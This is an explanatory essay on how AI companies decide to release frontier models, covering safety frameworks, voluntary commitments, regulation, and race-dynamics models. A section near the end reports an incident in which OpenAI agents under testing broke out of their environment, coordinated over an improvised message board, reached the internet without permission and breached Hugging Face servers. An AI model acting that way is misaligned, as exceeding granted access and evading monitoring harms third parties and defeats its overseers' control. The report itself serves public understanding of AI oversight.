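# Regulation and Voluntary Company Guidelines in AI Release Decisions

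## What is an AI release decision, and what can guide or bind it?

A release decision is a company's choice of whether to make an AI model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. These decisions matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A model that helps a chemist or a programmer may also help someone plan an attack, so the terms of its release also affect people who don't use it.

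Developers have mostly made release decisions alone. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) found no standards body that could settle what a responsible release is, and concluded that developers largely determined how their systems were released. Companies still have much of that freedom. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. A company can withhold a model from general release and still give it to selected customers or use it internally.

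### The parts of the decision

Much of what outsiders know about these choices comes from safety frameworks, in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff carry out a "critical capability assessment" before Google first gives a new frontier model to anyone outside the company. They assess how close the model is to certain abilities, such as giving people with modest resources real help with a biological or chemical weapon. A later version gets a new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A small release to trusted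 testers can go ahead without an assessment if Google's internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. The framework sets no minimum testing time. Google also sets its own definition of "frontier", which compares a model only with other Google models.

It is harder to say what result would stop a release. OpenAI uses two thresholds, which it explained when it revised its framework. A model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" when it could open new ones. A model that reaches High can still be released, but OpenAI must first add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI wants such safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind asks for a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.

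Both procedures end with someone judging what is sufficient or acceptable, and Google DeepMind can consider other companies' releases when it makes that judgement. If a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections, Google DeepMind treats the added harm from its own release as probably low. One company's careless release can therefore lower the standard that the next company's release has to meet.

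Some safeguards limit how people use the model. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for misuse, close accounts and check who their users are. Other safeguards protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring, so it matters a great deal who gets access and whether that access includes the weights.

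### From internal use to open weights

People often argue about release as a contest between "open" and "closed" models. Seger and colleagues call this a false dichotomy in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), and they take their alternative from Solaiman, who arranged the options along a gradient. She drew it from the generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, and it has six levels:

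- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher was an example.
- **Staged release.** The developer makes the system available in steps and watches for harm in between. OpenAI brought out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- **Hosted access.** The developer runs the model on its own servers and people use it through a website or app, as with ChatGPT.
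- **API access.** Programmers connect their own software to the developer's servers. The developer can log what they do, limit it and cut them off.
- **Downloadable.** The developer publishes the weights but withholds other parts, such as the training data. Most people now call such a model "open-weight".
- **Fully open.** Weights, code, data and documentation are all public, as with BLOOM, which a volunteer research community built.

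Staged release differs from the other options in this list because it is more a series of access levels than a single level. GPT-2's staged release ended with the model available to download. The stages don't always go as planned. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

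Solaiman treats the choice between a public release and a gated one as separate from these levels. Gating, or restricted access, limits the model to vetted users. It works tolerably well for hosted services, where the developer can revoke access, but badly for downloads, because people share the files. Restricted access does not always mean tighter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for a tiered system in which it could adjust its standard safeguards for partners, and would compensate by first vetting them for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work.

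Moving toward the open end of the gradient increases scrutiny but reduces the developer's control. Outside researchers can examine an open system far more thoroughly than a closed one, but its developer can no longer monitor how people use it. Publishing the weights is also the only part of a release decision that a company cannot reverse.

A model's place on the gradient does not determine how many people can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning that a component is available, from access, meaning that somebody has the money, skill and equipment to use it. The paper estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. A closed model behind a simple chat window can reach far more people, including those with few technical skills who want to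 misuse it.

Companies have also come to see risk in models that are only used internally. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and includes a section on review before internal deployment. Companies therefore make part of the release decision before anyone outside has seen the model.

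### Who decides inside a company

At OpenAI, a team of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major model releases, but there is some dispute about how much power it has. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which would include halting a release.

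Google DeepMind lets an external deployment proceed only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't name the people who make up that function. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and it has a say over who the reviewers are, but neither power lets it veto a launch.

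The public usually learns the outcome from a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards that the developer typically publishes at release. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, is a typical example. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the model had not met a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged its own model against it and reported the result.

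### From guideline to prior approval

Five kinds of instrument can shape such a decision from inside or outside the company. They run from the loosest to the firmest:

| Instrument | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guideline | The company, which can rewrite it | The company, and any outsiders it invites | Criticism, perhaps the loss of staff or customers |
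| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with a government | Mostly the companies, sometimes outside evaluators | Public embarrassment and lost goodwill |
| Law that makes a company publish and follow its own safety framework | The company, on subjects that the law lists | A public authority, against the company's own text | A fine |
| Law that sets the standard itself | A legislature or regulator | A regulator or independent auditors | A fine, or an order to fix or withdraw the product |
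| Prior government approval | The government | The government, before release | No lawful release; a penalty for going ahead anyway |

A voluntary guideline is weak because the company that wrote it can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and the version that took effect in July 2026 was the ninth since September 2023. Revising a policy is not a sign of bad faith, since knowledge of the risks changes quickly.

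A voluntary commitment adds a second party, which makes it harder for a company to drop quietly. The most prominent recent one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Under the one-page accord, companies are to check their models in four layers, two of which are assessment by outsiders and review by an independent board committee. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

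California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act belongs to the middle row of the table. A large developer still chooses most of the content of its safety framework, but once it publishes the framework, departing from it becomes a legal matter. OpenAI now keeps two documents for this reason. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is meant to show how its practices fit the California act and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The weakness of this kind of law is that a company that makes few or vague promises has little to breach.

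When a law sets the standard itself, a company can't loosen its obligations by rewriting its own policy. For car safety in the United States, the government writes the standards, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and the regulator can force a recall. The EU's AI Act is the closest equivalent for frontier models. It requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, though much of the detail is in a code of practice that companies may choose to sign.

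The United States requires prior approval for new medicines, which a manufacturer may not sell until the Food and Drug Administration has agreed. Early access to an AI model alone gives officials information, and perhaps influence, but no power to refuse its release. In May 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. A presidential order in June then set up a 30-day review period, down from 90 days in a draft, as PPC Land reported. Fortune (2026) suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry, and noted that the administration had presented the scheme as voluntary collaboration. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes much further, proposing that regulators, instead of developers,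 administer the tiers that determine who may use which capabilities.

"Voluntary" and "binding" are best understood as the ends of this scale, because a company can face legal action over a promise it didn't have to make. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and for years it has brought cases against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. A company that claimed to have run a safety test it never ran could face the same kind of case. It is harder to show that a statement of intent is false, especially when the company has reserved the right to change its mind, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic both do. Statements to investors carry a further risk, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Zinner notes that the day after the date on the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus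 saying that it *had* met the same threshold, based on what it expected from future models, though both statements may be true.

Instruments also move along the scale. Company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation. The White House Accord could also become binding, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was weighing whether to give it legal force. A statute can also move the other way, because one with small fines and no inspectors may restrain a company less than a promise closely watched by its staff and customers.

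The central claim in this debate is that companies can work out in their guidelines what caution means, but that regulation is needed to keep caution from putting them at a competitive disadvantage. A developer that tests for another month, or keeps a model from most customers, bears the cost itself, while a less careful rival gains the commercial advantage of releasing first. A law can bind both companies, whereas the careful developer's guidelines can't bind its rival. Google DeepMind concedes part of this point in its framework, saying that its adoption of certain protections would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", but argues that a careful company can also lead others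 to improve, because recruits and customers reward good practice and rivals then copy it. The stronger this effect is, the less need there is for regulation, but Amodei still asks for legislation even though he has every reason to believe in the effect.

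## Why might a company that wants to be careful release early?

If two companies each expect to lose customers by waiting, both may release a model sooner than either would like. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it gains by not cooperating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied the concept to AI companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI warned that competitive pressure could lead companies to invest too little in safety.

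A company "cooperates", in the narrow sense used here, if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the study of social effects, which includes being willing to delay a release. It can still compete on everything else.

### What normally makes products safe

Most companies have good commercial reasons not to sell dangerous products. Customers pay less for products they believe are unsafe, and accidents damage a company's reputation. Courts can make the company pay for the harm, and regulators can fine it or ban the product. Drug companies also benefit from getting to market quickly, but they don't generally compete by cutting their safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

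These pressures may be weaker for AI. Few customers could judge the safety of a complex model for themselves, so it is hard for them to reward safer companies. They could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that works poorly if the first serious accident is irreversible. Developers have a milder version of the same problem. Nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its decisions, so a company may sincerely overestimate how safe its own model is.

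Liability works best when a product injures an identifiable person who can sue. Some AI harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have many victims and many causes. Others could be too large for the company or its insurer to cover. A company with $10 billion in assets has little financial reason to distinguish between a $10 billion accident and a $100 billion one, since either would ruin it. The victims may also be people who never bought the product, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing them.

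The paper also describes risks of regulation. Officials who can't measure a model's risks may set rules that are too strict or too lax. A company can move to a country with looser rules, and governments may then compete to attract it. Law may also fail to keep up with the technology, and badly designed rules can increase the danger. When the paper appeared, there was hardly any law aimed specifically at AI. California and the EU have since passed some, but customers still depend largely on what the developer chooses to test and report.

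### Two companies and three months of testing

An example with invented figures shows how competition can lead a careful company to release early. Two companies share a market worth 100, and each can either test its model for three more months or release it now. If only one releases early, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. If both make the same choice, they get 50 each. The chance of an accident is 10% after an early release and 1% after the extra testing. An accident costs the company responsible 50 and the public 400.

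The expected cost of accidents to a company is therefore 5 if it releases early (10% of 50) and 0.5 if it waits. Subtracting these costs from the companies' market shares gives the following payoffs, with company A's first:

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 49.5 and 49.5 | 29.5 and 65 |
| **A releases early** | 65 and 29.5 | 45 and 45 |

Company A gets 15.5 more by rushing than by waiting, whatever Company B does. If B waits, A gets 65 by rushing and 49.5 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 45 by rushing and 29.5 by waiting. B faces the same figures, so both rush and get 45 each, although they would each get 49.5 if both waited.

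The public's expected loss is 8 if both companies wait (two 1% chances of losing 400) and 80 if both rush. Rushing therefore leaves the public 72 worse off, but the two companies only 9 worse off between them.

The result depends on the head start, the commercial gain from releasing before a rival. In the example it is worth 20, the difference between taking 70 and taking 50. Releasing early also adds 4.5 to a company's expected accident costs, so the net gain is 15.5. If the head start were worth less than 4.5, waiting would be better whatever the rival did. Waiting would also be better if an accident cost the company more than about 222, as it would if the company had to pay for the public's losses too. A government can change these figures through penalties and compulsory waiting periods.

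It is unclear whether AI companies gain much from a head start. The first company may secure scarce researchers and hardware, and its customers may find it inconvenient to switch later. But a company that enters second can copy the first one's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite arguments that late entrants often do better. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction that the race will happen.

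Real companies also have reasons for caution that the example leaves out. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may care more about reliability than about having the newest model, which makes a head start less valuable. An accident can damage a company's reputation for years, so a loss of 50 may be too low. If these effects are strong enough, companies will compete on good practice, as Amodei hopes.

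The most important omission is probably that companies face this choice repeatedly. AI companies release new models several times a year, and a company that rushes today may face a rival that rushes next time. Suppose each company waits until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. Rushing first brings a company 65 in that round and 45 in each later one, while waiting brings 49.5 in every round. Waiting is the better choice if a company values the next round more than 77.5% as much as the present one.

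For companies that compete every few months, 77.5% isn't a demanding figure. The harder requirement is that each company can see whether the other has cut its tests. A further requirement is that neither expects to get so far ahead that the later rounds stop mattering. Askell and colleagues agree that modeling the competition as a single round is too pessimistic, but add that very rapid progress would make the real situation more like a single round.

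### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make it likelier that companies will cooperate. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the table above:

- **High trust.** Each company is more confident that the other will be careful.
- **Shared upside.** Both gain more when both are careful (49.5 in the example).
- **Low exposure.** A company loses less if it is careful and its rival isn't (29.5).
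- **Low advantage.** A company gains less by rushing while its rival is careful (65).
- **Shared downside.** Both do worse when both rush (45), so they have more reason to avoid it.

In the example, trust alone would not stop A from rushing, because A would gain 15.5 by rushing even if it were certain that B would wait. Trust would matter if, for example, customers and staff punished a company for rushing while its rival was being careful, leaving it with 48 instead of 65. A careful company would then prefer to wait if it expected its rival to wait, but would still rush if it expected its rival to rush. With these figures, waiting is the better choice only if the company is more than about 91% confident that its rival will wait too.

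A company may sincerely support a shared standard but refuse to follow it alone, because doing so would require a lot of confidence that competitors will follow it too. A company that promises to pause regardless of what rivals do is highly exposed if they continue, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause. Trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves, because a company that sees its rival cut corners has less reason to be careful the next time.

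The paper suggests that companies could improve their chances of cooperating by correcting false beliefs about one another's intentions, working together on safety research, opening more of their development to outside scrutiny and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Companies can do most of this without a law. But regulation can change the payoffs directly by making it impossible or expensive to gain from neglecting safety, whereas companies that rely on trust have to build it first.

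### More rivals, and better-informed rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI and examines how the danger changes with the number of competitors and what they know about one another. This is a more drastic contest than a race to release the next commercial model.

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers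 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all *n* teams take the same precautions, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also accepts an extra *ε* of risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

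*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

Teams take fewer precautions when there are more teams or when the teams are more hostile to each other. They take more precautions when *μ* is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If *μ* is at least *e* × *n*, the level of hostility multiplied by the number of teams, every team chooses complete safety.

Knowledge makes matters worse. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

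| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, a team that is far ahead can be safe, but one with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front. A close rival is more likely when there are more teams, so adding teams increases the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

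In this example, two teams with no information are perfectly safe and five are not. This might favour having very few frontier developers, but the exact percentages are unreliable because the model has a single race, a single winner and no customers. Its lesson about close competition is probably more useful, because Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder between close rivals.

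The finding about knowledge and the call for more openness conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues looked at what teams know about capability, whereas openness about safety tests and release decisions can build trust. A system card contains both kinds of information. A company that learns from a rival's card that it is slightly behind may hurry, even if the card also reassures it that the rival tested carefully.

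A company may release early even if an accident could ruin it as well as the public. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the Armstrong model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The teams still cut their precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which companies deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be.

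In the two-company example, if every accident cost both companies 50, whoever caused it, each would get only 40 when both rushed, but would still gain an extra 15.5 by rushing. A company can't avoid the cost of its rival's accidents by being careful, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. The cost of its own accidents does, and a large enough one would make it wait. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains a company only if the company believes its own caution makes the catastrophe less likely. A company that expects someone else to release an equally dangerous model anyway may not believe this.

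### Reports of shortened testing at OpenAI

There is some evidence that release dates have reduced the time for safety testing, though most of it comes from press reports about one company, OpenAI. These reports show more clearly that OpenAI was in a hurry than why it was.

The earliest of the three main cases is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's testers compressed the model's evaluation for catastrophic risks into one week. Three unnamed people said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

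OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said the timing was "squeezed" but a week was enough. He also described a fallback plan, agreed with company leaders in April, under which OpenAI would respond to alarming results by launching an earlier version that the team had already tested.

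The critics and the company agree on the length of the tests, so this is the best-supported part of the account, though it rests on interviews. The fallback plan would have let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. But OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to study the results. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass. The report describes no harm that a longer test would have prevented, and it does not show that a particular rival's plans determined the date.

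In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put the time at six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had also become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless". When a reporter asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

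This report fits the theory best, since OpenAI's testing time fell as competition with Google, Meta and xAI grew. In the Armstrong model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its rivals catch up. But testing time is an imperfect measure of care, because testers can automate checks and reuse earlier work, and a modest update may need less testing than GPT-4 did. The claim that testing became less thorough answers part of this objection, but it comes from anonymous sources.

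The third case has the strongest documentary evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The New York Times later reported that two OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives months earlier. Its reporters saw emails in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026, republished by The Straits Times).

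The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the report, but that passage doesn't make clear whether this reply was also in the emails. The workers, who spoke without authorisation, said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, blames a "greedy company". The emails show that executives were warned, but not that acting on the warning would have prevented the breach.

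OpenAI's technical report shows more specific signs, as described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). About a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen an agent, a model that acts on its own, using an improvised message board. The team had also seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. Responders traced the alert to agents that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

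Sabin does not report that the on-call staff were thinking about a release date. They may simply have misjudged the danger through the overconfidence that Askell and colleagues warned about, which can occur without a competitor. The evidence for commercial pressure is the executives' reported reply to the earlier emails.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and promptly fixes vulnerabilities that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

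The breach hurt OpenAI too. By late August it had paused some of its model work, delayed its next model, Astra, and come under investigation by Alabama's attorney general. A company that expects such consequences has more reason to be careful, as it would in the two-company example if an accident did more damage to the company responsible. The incident also exposes a gap in that example, which assumes that extra testing always makes an accident less likely. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so three more months of testing under the same weak monitoring would have given them more time to do harm.

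## What have companies promised about releases, and what do the promises leave open?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made several joint promises to governments and written safety frameworks of their own. Most of these require the companies to test and report, but very few require them to hold a model back. How much a promise restrains a company depends on its wording: what the company must do before release, who judges whether it has done so, and when it may release the model anyway.

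### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, whose introduction says a company must establish that a product is safe before the public can use it. The numbered commitments are weaker. In them, the companies promise to test their models and report the results, but not to withhold a model that does badly in those tests.

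In the first commitment, the companies promised to red-team every major public release covered by the text, using both independent experts and their own staff to attack the model and find its weaknesses. These testers would check whether the model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, control physical systems or copy itself. They would also check for bias. Under the sixth commitment, the companies would publish a report on each significant release, covering the safety tests, the model's limitations and the red-teaming results. They could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

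Neither commitment sets a pass mark or a minimum testing time, so OpenAI broke no time requirement by testing GPT-4o for one week. A company could test a model thoroughly, find a serious problem, release the model anyway, and still keep both commitments by describing the problem in its report.

The other six have less to do with the decision to release. Companies promised to protect unreleased weights, partly to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". That promise guards against thieves and disloyal staff, but a company can still publish its weights on purpose. Companies also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and study harms to society. The eighth commitment favours release, because it is to develop *and deploy* frontier models that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

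The July text covers only models that are more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which it illustrates with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means at the time of each new release, the promises don't cover a model that matches the leading one without surpassing it, even though companies close behind the leader have some of the strongest reasons to hurry.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Suppose the leading model scores 90 on some overall measure and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company builds a model that scores 65, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. The September text also added qualifications, though. For instance, companies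 need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In both versions, the testing and reporting duties apply only to public releases, which leaves out models a company uses internally.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They didn't specify which country's regulations would count, or who would decide. California's frontier AI law now covers some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its promise has lapsed. The White House, which sponsored the commitments, described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and expected new laws to follow.

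### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the first collective promise not to release a model under certain conditions. The signatories included the main American developers, China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. The company would assess its models before deployment and explain how it would keep the risk below the thresholds. If it could not keep a model's risk below them, it would not develop or deploy that model.

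This is much firmer than the White House text, because a bad result has a consequence. But the company controls each step that leads to that consequence. It sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others where it thinks that appropriate, and then judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can also revise its framework when it is about to cross a threshold. It may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase the risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

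The Seoul commitments have no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. The companies' own frameworks do.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a promise that became harder to keep as models improved. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

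The policy implied that if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause until they were. The first version allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

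Other changes were smaller, and not all of them loosened the policy. Version 2.0 also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this revision minor, but it shows that a company can meet a standard partly by narrowing it.

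Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will pursue whatever others do from those it believes the whole industry should adopt. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. The general promise to pause is gone. Three other things partly take its place:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work and grades its own progress. It describes them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".
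- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of the danger from its models and of the safeguards in place, with some redactions.
- **External review.** In certain circumstances, experts without major conflicts of interest examine a nearly complete copy of the report and publish their review. Anthropic appoints them. When version 3.0 appeared, none of its models yet required such a review, though the company was running trials.

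The reports must discuss any gap between Anthropic's own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. But disclosing a gap doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay a model until the gap is closed.

An appendix contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if it considers itself the leader in the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met, and the promise to delay doesn't apply if it is level with a rival or slightly behind.

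Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but it found that uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading anyone else to act.

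The second reason is politics. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed its thresholds, but it found that they had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress in Washington.

The third is that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which called protecting weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

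Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when the safeguards can't be built. If the level 4 safeguards turned out to be impossible, Anthropic would have had to wait under the old policy. Critics also fear that, without fixed lines, danger will grow a little with each model and never reach a point that forces a decision. Anthropic's own account of the old policy partly supports them. The company says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, because it needed them to comply with level 3. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will exert similar pressure, but the roadmap sets goals, while the classifiers were built to meet a requirement.

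The third reason therefore explains well why Anthropic would have had to pause, but not why it shouldn't. To justify dropping the pause, Anthropic also has to argue that stopping alone would do little good because less careful companies would carry on. This is the collective action problem again, and the argument is quite plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that earns its money by releasing models. Either way, the rewrite supports the case for regulation, because one of the companies most committed to its own guidelines decided that it could not keep the strictest of them while its rivals were free to ignore it.

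The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. Anthropic could say that a risk is tolerable if rivals have already created it, but then the Seoul promise would depend on competitors too.

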